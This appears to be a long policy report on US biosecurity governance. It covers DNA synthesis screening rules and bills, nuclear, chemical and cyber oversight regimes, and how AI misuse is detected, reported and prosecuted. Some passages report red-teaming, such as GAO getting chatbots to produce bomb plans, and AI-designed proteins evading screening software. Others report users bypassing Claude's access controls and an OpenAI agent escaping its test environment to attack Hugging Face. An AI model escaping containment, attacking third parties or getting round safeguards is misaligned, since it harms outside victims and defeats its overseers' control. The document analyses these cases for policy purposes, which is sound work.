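The FBI is among the authorities that receive reports of suspicious orders. The 2024 framework asked suppliers to make these reports. Under the new policy, verified screeners will also report flagged orders directly, and suppliers will report concerns they can't resolve. NIST will set the timelines and procedures. Direct reporting should help when a supplier is reluctant to report a good customer, but it could also send the FBI many legitimate orders. How useful the reports are will depend on how well NIST defines a flag.

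### Whom the policy leaves out

The policy does not cover private customers, such as venture-funded start-ups and hobbyists. NTI quotes it as saying that agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but finds no mechanism to achieve this.

Suppliers will still screen many private orders. A large supplier that needs certification to sell to universities may find it simpler to screen every customer than to run two systems, although according to NTI it is not required to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The policy may therefore improve screening most at companies that already did some.

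Melissa Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that conditions for access to the American market may also spread screening abroad through economic incentives, without a treaty. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. The American incentive is weak, though, for a supplier that doesn't sell to American universities. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, so an American policy alone can't cover the market. That figure is a share of companies, not sales, so it is a poor measure of how much DNA they ship.

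AI developers have no clear duty either, the Congressional Research Service notes. The developer of a genome-design model need not warn NIST if the model produces sequences that current screening software misses, even though the developer may be the first to know. NIST could ask for this information, and a responsible developer would probably provide it.

Money is another weakness, because NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". If Congress doesn't pay for the work, NIST may verify few screeners or test them rarely, while universities still have to find certified suppliers by October 2027. House bill H.R. 3029 would authorise $5 million a year from 2026 to 2030 for NIST's work on screening standards, according to the text on congress.wiki. That is half of CAISI's total budget, but the bill predates the new policy, so its sponsors weren't budgeting for verification on this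 scale.

Finally, a later President can revise or drop the policy. The policy also calls for a review at least every four years. Regular review makes sense for a technology that changes this quickly, but a supplier deciding whether to invest in better screening has to guess whether the requirement will last.

### What three experts made of it

Three biosecurity experts gave mixed assessments to the journal Science. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, summarised the article for a Chinese science newspaper.

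Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy as a start and said it would make DNA harder to misuse. But he found some key terms vague, and thought a determined person could get around the 50-nucleotide minimum by using more than one supplier. A lower minimum catches shorter sequences but raises more false alarms, because short sequences are more likely to match something dangerous by chance. Fifty is much stricter than 200, but a supplier that sees only its own orders can still miss a pattern across several companies. Esvelt also regretted that the policy binds only researchers with federal money, and expected it to create a lot of work for university biosafety officers. He hoped it would push suppliers to screen every customer, which would hinder a skilled person acting alone.

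Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but only one tool among many. She points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch. The rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones, and many older machines are already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks but doesn't require them. Gronvall would put more money into vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences that work against natural outbreaks as well as deliberate ones. Those defences still help after screening has failed, which is a good argument for funding them as well as screening.

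Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress, but he worried that NIST has to do a lot in a short time without knowing whether it will get the money. Of all the criticisms, the government could address this one fastest. It would also be the most damaging if it proved right, because without working verification the new policy would look much like the old one with heavier penalties.

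### Can the software recognise what AI designs?

Matching orders against known threats can miss dangerous proteins, because two proteins can do the same job even if their sequences look quite different. AI design tools are good at finding such alternatives. A study led by Microsoft researchers, published in Science in October 2025, tested how much this weakens screening.

The researchers used freely available AI tools to generate tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, such as toxins. They then ran the corresponding genetic sequences through the kind of screening software that DNA suppliers use, which did not reliably detect them. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the software's makers on an update. The updated tools caught, on average, about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to keep the original protein's function.

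The whole test took place on computers. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that the researchers did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous. They used computer predictions to estimate which designs were likely to work, so the 3% that the software missed is a share of plausible designs, not of toxins known to work. The study also dealt with individual proteins, so it did not measure how well the software would recognise a whole virus designed by AI.

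The screening companies shipped their fixes before the paper came out, which suggests that the researchers handled a dangerous finding well. But the fixes depended on a few companies choosing to cooperate and on suppliers installing the update. Design tools will keep improving, so software that passed a test in 2025 may fail one in 2027. Someone has to pay for updates, check that they work and make sure that suppliers use them. The new policy gives much of that job to NIST, which can do it only if it has the money.

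Better matching may not be enough in the long run. The 2024 framework tried to address this by planning a shift from screening for resemblance to screening for function, but predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does is much harder than comparing it with a database. For some designs, nobody will know what the sequence does without making it. Checking the customer helps because it doesn't depend on recognising the sequence. A supplier that can't interpret an unusual order can still ask who wants it and why, provided the software has flagged it.

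### A mandate for every supplier

Only Congress can require all suppliers to screen orders. On 29 January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says the bill would require all suppliers that sell to American customers to screen orders, and would set up audits and adversarial testing. The bill would also order a wider assessment of the government's biosecurity powers.

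In *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*, Fleetwood opposes the bill but quotes much of its text. According to the quoted text, the regulations would replace voluntary federal guidance, and a cabinet secretary would list the sequences of concern after consulting other agencies, industry and researchers. Violations could bring penalties of up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation, more than the basic maximum under the Select Agent Program.

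| | NSTM-6 | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life-sciences money, and the suppliers that want their business | All suppliers selling to American customers |
| How officials check | NIST verifies screening software and red-teams suppliers | Audits and adversarial testing |
| Penalty | Loss of funding; False Claims Act liability | Civil penalties |
| Who can undo it | The President | Congress |

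The newer bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August and referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), which says the bill is meant to improve the security of DNA synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". This wording suggests that the bill would rest on Congress's power over trade, so it could apply to suppliers whether or not their customers have grants. It is probably the bill from Republican August Pfluger and Democrat Chrissy Houlahan that ChinaTalk describes as narrower than the Senate's.

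NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to combine them. Its preferred version would cover every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, for sales to both foreign and American customers. The Commerce Department would have to issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years, and NIST would test the software against sequences designed by AI. Neither bill appears to have had a floor vote by early December, and both lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts them. NTI seems to have accepted that they will lapse, since it wants the next Congress to enact legislation early in its term.

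Requiring every supplier to screen would also make it much less harmful to publish a list of certified suppliers. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. It also wants to keep it hard for a bad actor to work out which suppliers might let an order through. But under the new policy customers must be able to find out which suppliers are certified, and a public list would also reveal which ones aren't.

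### The open letter

On 3 June 2026, scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials published an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory, as GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports. They wanted uniform rules for all manufacturers and a duty to keep records so that investigators could trace orders. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize for designing proteins by computer, also signed.

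The letter called this "a rare moment of agreement across stakeholders that are often at odds". The agreement is real, but ChinaTalk observes that AI developers bear little of the burden of screening, which falls mainly on DNA suppliers. An AI executive can sincerely believe in screening and also prefer it to a law that regulates AI models.

The suppliers' support is more persuasive because they would bear the costs. Leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA signed the letter, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The foundation helped organise the letter. The companies also have a commercial motive, since a mandate would impose the same costs on competitors that now skip screening. That motive supports their main argument that a voluntary system puts the companies that follow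 it at a disadvantage.

### Cost, delay and start-ups

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a company that sells synthetic DNA, calls for a national screening law. He writes that screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally forces a company to turn away revenue, while a supplier that doesn't screen may win the sale. He worries that separate state rules, such as those in California bill AB 1864, would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

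Screening costs could rise relative to the price of DNA. Gronvall told KBIA, a Missouri radio station, some years ago that genes were getting cheaper while the cost of screening was "kind of fixed". Software can handle most orders, but a highly paid employee has to review possible matches. Two hours of review cost the same for a $50 order as for a $5,000 one, so the burden is heaviest for suppliers with many small orders and for new suppliers without a compliance team.

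A two-week delay in a DNA order may matter little to a large drug company but a lot to a start-up with six months of cash left. A start-up's sequences may also be its most valuable secret, and it has to trust the supplier, the screening company and possibly the government to protect them. The 2023 companion guide already recommended that suppliers protect customers whose orders contained sequences of concern. A mandate would need at least that much protection, because start-ups could no longer choose a supplier that doesn't screen orders.

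Fleetwood objects more broadly that the government would control the sequences scientists need to make vaccines during a pandemic. "Control" is too strong, because the provisions he quotes require suppliers to screen those sequences but don't forbid their sale. However, in the first weeks of an outbreak many laboratories would order parts of the same virus at once, and screening might flag every order. A good rule would let suppliers approve known laboratories in advance.

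Large suppliers would also have more influence over the rules than small ones. Melissa Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its own regulator, among the risks. Big companies could support expensive requirements partly because their smaller rivals can't afford them. Hopkins recommends expanding the American screening-as-a-service industry, so that small suppliers that can't build their own screening systems could buy the service. Free screening software already exists, so much of the remaining expense is paying an expert to review flagged orders, and small suppliers could share that expert too.

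## How are chemical, nuclear and cyber misuse covered?

Checking DNA orders controls a material. Nuclear law controls information as well as materials, chemical law focuses on certain substances and the sites that hold them, and cyber policy deals with attacks that need no dangerous material. Of the three, nuclear law comes closest to governing what information an AI model may provide to its users.

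| Field | Who leads | Main statutes | Are private actors bound? | Does the power reach an AI model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Nobody overall; two agencies share the Select Agent Program | Bioterrorism act of 2002 | Yes, if they hold listed agents | No |
| Nuclear | Nuclear Regulatory Commission for civilian materials; Energy Department for weapons and secrets | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Yes | Possibly, through the information it gives out |
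| Chemical | Nobody for site security since 2023; BIS and the State Department for treaty duties | Chemical weapons act of 1998 | Yes for treaty duties, no for site security | No |
| Cyber | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for civilian networks; NSA for military and classified ones | Computer crime act of 1986; incident reporting act of 2022 | Yes by criminal law; the general reporting duty is not yet in force | Only in voluntary tests |

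### Licences for nuclear materials

Anyone holding more than small amounts of nuclear material in the United States needs a licence under the Atomic Energy Act, regardless of who funds the work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent agency, licenses uranium and thorium, the plutonium and enriched uranium that can fuel a bomb, and the radioactive by-products that hospitals and factories use. Most states license the less dangerous materials under agreements with the commission. An applicant must show what the material is for, that its staff can handle it and that the site can protect it. Holders of weapons-usable material must also account for it precisely and guard it. The commission can inspect a site, fine its owner or revoke the licence.

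The Select Agent Program works in much the same way, but it controls organisms that reproduce. Making bomb fuel takes a reactor or an enrichment plant, which is expensive and hard to hide. A microbiologist can grow a few bacteria into billions overnight, and many pathogens also exist in nature. An inspector therefore learns much less from counting every vial in a freezer than from weighing plutonium.

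### Information that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act also controls information called Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to generate energy. Unless the government has declassified it, this information is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even if the author is a private citizen who has never seen a government document. Someone who discloses it to harm the United States or help a foreign country can go to prison for life, and the government can ask a court to block publication.

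On this reading, a chatbot that worked out a usable weapon design from published physics would be producing Restricted Data. It is much less clear that its developer would be guilty of a crime, because guilt depends on what the developer intended or had reason to believe. No court seems to have applied the act to an AI model's output. In the best-known test of the act, in 1979, a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author said he had put together from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule is compatible with the First Amendment.

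A separate Energy Department rule requires Americans to get authorisation before they help foreign nuclear programmes with certain technology, even if that technology is unclassified. The rule exempts public information, but it might apply to a company that trained a model on a reactor maker's private data and sold access abroad.

Controlling information works fairly well for nuclear weapons because the science developed in government laboratories, and most of the people who know the important details hold security clearances. The scarcity of materials is a second safeguard, since someone with a stolen design still needs plutonium. Information control would be more valuable in biology, where materials are much easier to get and a leak can therefore do more harm. But it is also less practical there, because universities around the world publish methods and genetic sequences, doctors and vaccine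 makers rely on them, and a rule making them secret now would come decades too late.

### The nuclear agency and AI developers

AI companies can't easily test a model for secret information that they aren't allowed to have. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons and works to stop their spread, has helped Anthropic with such testing. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the agency began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment.

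After a year of testing, the agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic use it without seeing the underlying secrets. Anthropic built a classifier from the list and tested it on artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). The agency confirmed the labels without seeing any real user's conversations.

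Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the company's classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were about weapons, which leaves roughly 80 harmless ones in a set of 300. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations would have about a one in five chance of flagging none of those 80. In real use, where almost every conversation is harmless, that error rate would produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

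Anthropic has since run the classifier on a share of Claude's actual traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it wrongly flagged people who were only discussing current affairs. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly cleared them. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but testers who write deliberately alarming prompts are probably easier to catch than a patient spy.

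Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They are not required to use it, and the NNSA's role in the project was based on cooperation rather than any power over AI companies. OpenAI has its own arrangement with the national laboratories. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* says the arrangement includes work on securing nuclear materials, and that OpenAI researchers with clearances will review some uses and advise on AI safety.

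### The chemical security programme that lapsed

For 16 years the government regulated security at sites with large stocks of dangerous chemicals. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) covered over 300 chemicals. Anyone who held more than a set amount of one had to report it to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a Homeland Security agency unrelated to CAISI). The rules applied to universities and farm suppliers as well as chemical plants. If CISA judged a site to be high-risk, its owner had to write a security plan, carry it out and accept inspections. The programme also checked people with access to the chemicals for links to terrorism.

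Congress had given the programme an expiry date. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked quick passage in the Senate, and the authority lapsed on 28 July. In *Chemical industry scrambles amid lapse of anti-terrorism program* (2023), Axios expected Congress to renew it that September. CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* shows that Congress had still not renewed it by mid-November 2026.

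Paul was partly right that every company already has an incentive to protect hazardous chemicals, but that incentive covers the company's own losses, not those of people who live nearby. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)*, an archived page that urges Congress to renew the programme, says more than a third of inspections had found security gaps. CISA oversaw 3,200 high-risk sites and was vetting about 9,000 names a month. The head of a trade group for chemical distributors told Axios that private companies can't do that vetting themselves because they have no access to the government's screening system.

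CISA still offers voluntary advice through its ChemLock programme. Chemical Facility Security News (2024), a specialist blog, gave up on renewal when Paul was about to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee, and suggested that Congress authorise and expand ChemLock instead. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, takes over the committee in January 2027. That removes one obstacle, though any senator can still object to a quick vote.

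Other chemical laws remain in force. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and the act that implements it makes it a crime to develop, make or possess a chemical weapon. The State Department represents the country under the treaty. BIS collects declarations from companies that make or use listed chemicals above certain amounts, and escorts international inspectors around their plants. It also controls exports of weapons ingredients and related equipment and know-how. The Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace safety regulator have rules to prevent chemical accidents, but these cover leaks and explosions more than theft.

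The criminal law can cover poisons that an AI model proposes and no official has heard of, because it defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose. A toxic substance counts even if it appears on no list, unless the person has it for a peaceful purpose. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, reported that their drug-discovery software had generated 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. They had no duty to declare anything, because BIS's rules apply to quantities of chemicals and they had made none of the molecules.

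### Who tests AI models for chemical risk?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) covers chemical misuse, at least on paper. When the Commerce Department renamed the office in 2025, it listed chemical weapons with cyber and biological threats among the risks to evaluate. But the pre-release results the office published in 2024 included no separate chemistry tests, and outsiders can't easily tell how much it has done since. Homeland Security's 2024 report on AI warned that known limits in the country's chemical security rules could make dangerous research outcomes worse, according to FedScoop. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) had lapsed most of a year before the department finished that report.

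AI companies also test their own models for chemical risk, and the voluntary September accord commits its six signatories to monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical threats, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, has also done some testing. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that GAO investigators got two popular chatbots to produce plans for building and detonating a bomb. GAO can report such a result to Congress but can't make a company fix its chatbot.

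### CISA and the NSA

CISA helps protect civilian networks. It can order civilian federal agencies to fix a flaw, but for the most part it can only advise private companies. The NSA, part of the Department of War, collects foreign intelligence and protects military and classified systems.

Both agencies help run the voluntary testing process that Trump ordered in June, but the NSA has the larger role. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part.

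Developers have a better reason to cooperate in cyber than in most fields, because the same model can attack a system and help repair it. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had found weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems within hours, in a joint exercise with intelligence agencies. Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems", but the official cautioned that finding a weakness so quickly did not mean Mythos could exploit it as quickly.

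### The unfinished reporting rule

In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Once CISA's rule under the act takes effect, companies in 16 sectors, including chemicals, nuclear power and information technology, will have to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) puts the number of organisations covered at about 316,000, based on CISA's estimate for the 2024 draft. If a company doesn't report, CISA will be able to subpoena it and the government can go to court, as Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) explains.

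CISA's cyber incident reporting rule is not in force yet. CISA missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and two later targets before sending the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the review was still going on in mid-November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. Some narrower duties already apply to cleared defence contractors, which have 72 hours to tell the Department of War about an incident, and to listed companies, which must disclose serious incidents to investors.

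The CIRCIA duty falls on the company that experiences an incident, so it may not reach the developer of an AI agent that attacks another company. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Under the proposed rule, Hugging Face would have had to report the attack if it was large enough to be covered. OpenAI could have argued that the incident happened to someone else, although the escape from its own test environment might count as an incident too. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that AI firms disclosed other breakouts weeks or months late, and some only after independent researchers had found them.

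### When a developer's agent attacks someone

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally, and a developer whose AI agent did so against the developer's wishes probably lacks that intent. A company that saw its agent attacking a stranger and let it continue would be in a much worse legal position. Victims can sue under the same act, but Congress expressly excluded claims for negligent design of software. But Clayton, the head of the Super Intelligence Force, said of AI agents that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

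That leaves mostly state law. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Force, has pointed to product liability and corporate responsibility, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. A victim could argue that the developer tested its agent carelessly, but courts have not settled when software counts as a product, and they often limit claims for purely financial loss. Developers also appear to have no general federal duty to notify a third party that an agent has attacked. Clayton has said that the Force is considering mandatory reporting.

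At its first meeting, in October, the Force agreed to develop procedures for AI laboratories to warn the government of breaches and other problems. It also added biosecurity to the agenda in Trump's announcement but discussed no new laws, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

On 12 November, members of the Force discussed ways for operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's account of an official statement. *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, a summary of a Bloomberg report in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, describes a more definite recommendation that agencies limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, perhaps longer, so that AI companies report them. The two versions differ on who would benefit, and the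 details of the second are uncertain because it relies on an official who spoke anonymously about a closed meeting.

An agency can promise not to use its own enforcement powers, but it can't cancel a victim's lawsuit or stop a state attorney general from acting. Admitting to careless conduct also shouldn't be enough to excuse it. CIRCIA takes a better approach by protecting the report. Regulators can't base a penalty solely on what a company reported under the act, but they can still use evidence they obtain elsewhere.

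### What could carry over to biology

The NNSA's work with Anthropic would be the easiest approach to copy for biology. CAISI and the agencies that understand biological weapons could use their knowledge to write a list of warning signs, and developers could test their classifiers against it without seeing the secret information behind it. False alarms would be a bigger problem than in the nuclear case, because many more people have legitimate reasons to ask about viruses than about warheads. The method would also do little about open-weight models, since a user who runs one privately can leave out the classifier.

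Nuclear-style secrecy could work only for small amounts of new information. Homeland Security's report suggested keeping some data, such as sequences linked to how harmful a pathogen is, out of the public databases used to train AI models. Callahan, whose office wrote the report, told FedScoop she also wanted owners of subscription databases to check their customers. Both ideas are reasonable for data that nobody has published yet. Two pairs of bills introduced in September 2026 would have CISA protect genetic databases and biotechnology as critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review (2026). The bills aim to keep malicious actors out of the data and would not stop a lawful owner from training a dangerous model on it. They face the same January deadline as the screening bills.

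Cyber incident reporting could be extended to biological misuse of AI if Congress changed who has to report. The victim of a cyberattack often knows about it and can call CISA, but the victims of an engineered virus may not fall ill for days and would not know that a chatbot had helped. The developer would have to report instead, and reports would be most useful before anyone was hurt, for example when a company finds a user working around its biological safeguards. Legal protection for the reports would make companies more willing to file them.

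A new vaccine takes months to develop and longer to distribute, so biology has no equivalent of a software patch. The case for rules that apply before any harm occurs, as nuclear licensing does and CFATS did, is therefore stronger for biology than for cyber misuse. Congress could keep a biosecurity statute from lapsing the way CFATS did by giving it no expiry date, though some members would probably demand one in return for their votes.

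## Who acts on suspected misuse, and which cases does no agency cover?

Preventive rules won't stop all misuse, and companies will often be the first to notice it. AI developers can see their users' requests and DNA suppliers can see their customers' orders, but federal investigators usually see neither until someone tells them. The FBI can then act against a person who wants a weapon, but it can do much less about a careless laboratory or a dangerous model.

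### What Anthropic noticed

The five biological cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 show how much a developer can see and how hard it is to know what a user intends. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes researchers who got around Claude's regional access controls and in some cases obscured what they were working on. Anthropic does not assert that these researchers intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

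One investigation began in May, when a safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Such research can help vaccine makers, but the work was to take place at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It traced the request to a service with dozens of life scientists among its users, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. Anthropic banned the accounts and told government authorities and the other affected AI companies, but the operator was back within days.

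In another case, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The researcher used only Anthropic's weakest class of models, which the company estimates gave mostly clerical help. A third user had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. In the last two cases, researchers were redesigning venoms and toxins, largely for stated medical purposes.

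Anthropic's classifier let most of the toxin work through, as the company had intended. It is meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and it can't distinguish an expert who wants a new compound as a painkiller from one who wants it as a poison. Anthropic banned the toxin researchers for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude, rules that a scientist doing the same work in Boston would not have broken.

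The outside experts who read the findings before publication were more alarmed than Anthropic. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using American models, according to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic claims less than that. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company doesn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon. Outsiders can't tell either, because Anthropic has published too little to identify the work. The company searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

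### Does a developer have to report a suspicious user?

No federal law appears to require an AI developer to report a user who seems to want a biological weapon. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies have written their own frameworks in the absence of a broad AI law. Anthropic writes that if malicious users were easy to recognise, it would report them to the authorities. This is company policy, and other developers need not share it.

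A single worrying conversation probably wouldn't count as a reportable incident under the California and New York laws either, at least if the safeguards worked and nobody was hurt. DNA suppliers will soon face a stricter rule than AI developers. Suppliers that want certification under the November screening policy must report flagged orders they can't resolve.

Developers also learn about weaknesses that no malicious user has found yet. OpenAI has offered up to $50,000 to people who discover a universal way around ChatGPT's biological safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service. A company that receives such a report can fix the problem without telling any federal agency.

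A reporting duty would have drawbacks. Novelists, students and frightened parents all ask chatbots about deadly diseases, and a company that feared a fine might report every one of them. The FBI would then have to find the few real threats among many useless tips. A duty to report what a company knows could also discourage it from looking for misuse. But the present arrangement relies on the judgement of whichever company the user chooses, and a developer that does no monitoring will have nothing to report.

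### The FBI and the bioweapons statute

If a company reports suspected misuse, the FBI is responsible for the case. Its Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate leads the bureau's work against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, according to HSToday's *Susan Ferensic Named Assistant Director of FBI’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate*.

The main criminal law is section 175 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which contains two offences. Anyone who knowingly develops, acquires or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon can go to prison for life. So can anyone who attempts, threatens or conspires to do so, or who knowingly helps a foreign state or an organisation to do so.

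Congress added the lesser offence in October 2001, during the investigation of the anthrax letters. It carries up to 10 years in prison for knowingly possessing an agent or toxin "of a type or in a quantity" not reasonably justified by a peaceful purpose, such as protection or genuine research. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the accused planned an attack. Keeping a dangerous bacterium in a garage without a scientific reason may be enough for a conviction.

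Both offences cover "any biological agent", whether or not it is on the select agent list, so they could apply to a virus designed by AI. Section 175b covers only select agents. It bars restricted people from having them and punishes anyone who transfers one to a person they know, or should suspect, is unregistered.

The statute is much less useful to prosecutors before a biological agent exists. Someone who has only asked a chatbot for advice doesn't possess one, so a prosecutor would probably have to charge an attempt, and courts generally require a substantial step towards the crime. A conspiracy requires at least two people, and a chatbot presumably doesn't count as a person. Prosecution is easier if the user has made a threat.

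If the developer did not know that its model gave dangerous help, it is unlikely to be guilty of anything, because it did not knowingly assist anyone. Its position would be worse if employees had read the conversations, understood that a weapons programme was behind them and kept the account open.

Section 175 covers conduct abroad only if an American commits the offence or is the victim of it. The researchers in Anthropic's cases were apparently working abroad for foreign institutions, so the statute probably wouldn't apply to most of them even if a prosecutor could prove what they intended. For suspected foreign programmes, the government would have to rely mainly on intelligence, diplomacy, sanctions and export controls. Congress also stated in a note to the original law that it did not mean to restrict peaceful research.

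The FBI and the Justice Department have also been losing experienced staff, according to Tucker and Durkin Richer's *U.S. faces elevated terrorism threats amid cuts at FBI and DOJ* (2026). A month later, the Associated Press reported in *Resignations and firings have depleted the FBI and Justice Department* (2026) that both were scrambling to rebuild. It isn't clear whether or how much the losses affected the weapons specialists. The Justice Department requests 14,190 agents in its *FY 2027 Budget Request at a Glance*, up from 12,902 in fiscal year 2026, but a new agent can't quickly replace someone who has spent years learning what to ask a virologist.

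### Homeland Security after its weapons office closed

The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, the Homeland Security office that wrote the 2024 report on AI and biological threats, no longer exists. *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (Coyle, 2026) reports that Congress directed the closure in the department's spending bill for fiscal year 2026. The department has divided the office's staff, money and functions among its other parts, and a civil servant now coordinates the work in place of an assistant secretary. In its summary of the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026), Legis1, a political news and data service, describes the closure as a major concession by Congress to the administration.

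DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics* counts 1,020 operations, engagements, training sessions and exercises by the office in 2025. Its BioWatch programme, which is meant to give early warning if someone releases a biological agent into the air, operated around the clock in 32 metropolitan areas.

Callahan, who headed the office until 2025, argued against dismantling it in *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, published in The Hill. In February 2026 Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, introduced a bill to keep the office authorised until 28 February 2027. The bill had not advanced by the start of May, according to Congress.wiki's *Preserving Counterterrorism Capabilities Act of 2026* (2026).

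Coyle has mixed feelings about the reorganisation. He thinks it makes sense for Customs and Border Protection to run the radiation detectors at ports, and for the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which already does much of the department's training, to take over the office's training. But he expects a coordinator to have much less influence than an assistant secretary. He also wants Congress to rewrite the founding statute, which in May still described an office that no longer existed.

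The closure changes little for AI developers because the office never had any power over them. It is more likely to affect work inside the government, where the office could commission projects that combined AI, chemistry and biology. A coordinator can still commission such projects if the offices that now employ the specialists agree to lend them.

The Department of Homeland Security's Science and Technology Directorate has made detecting biological and chemical threats one of its three main priorities. FedScoop's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026) reports that the directorate plans to hire staff and may add test sites in cities such as Austin, Miami and Seattle. Samuel Howerton, its chief scientist, said he worries about escapes caused by people with "nefarious intent" and by scientists who are "just kind of stupid". Detectors could help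 in both cases, but only after an escape has happened.

### The border and the hospital

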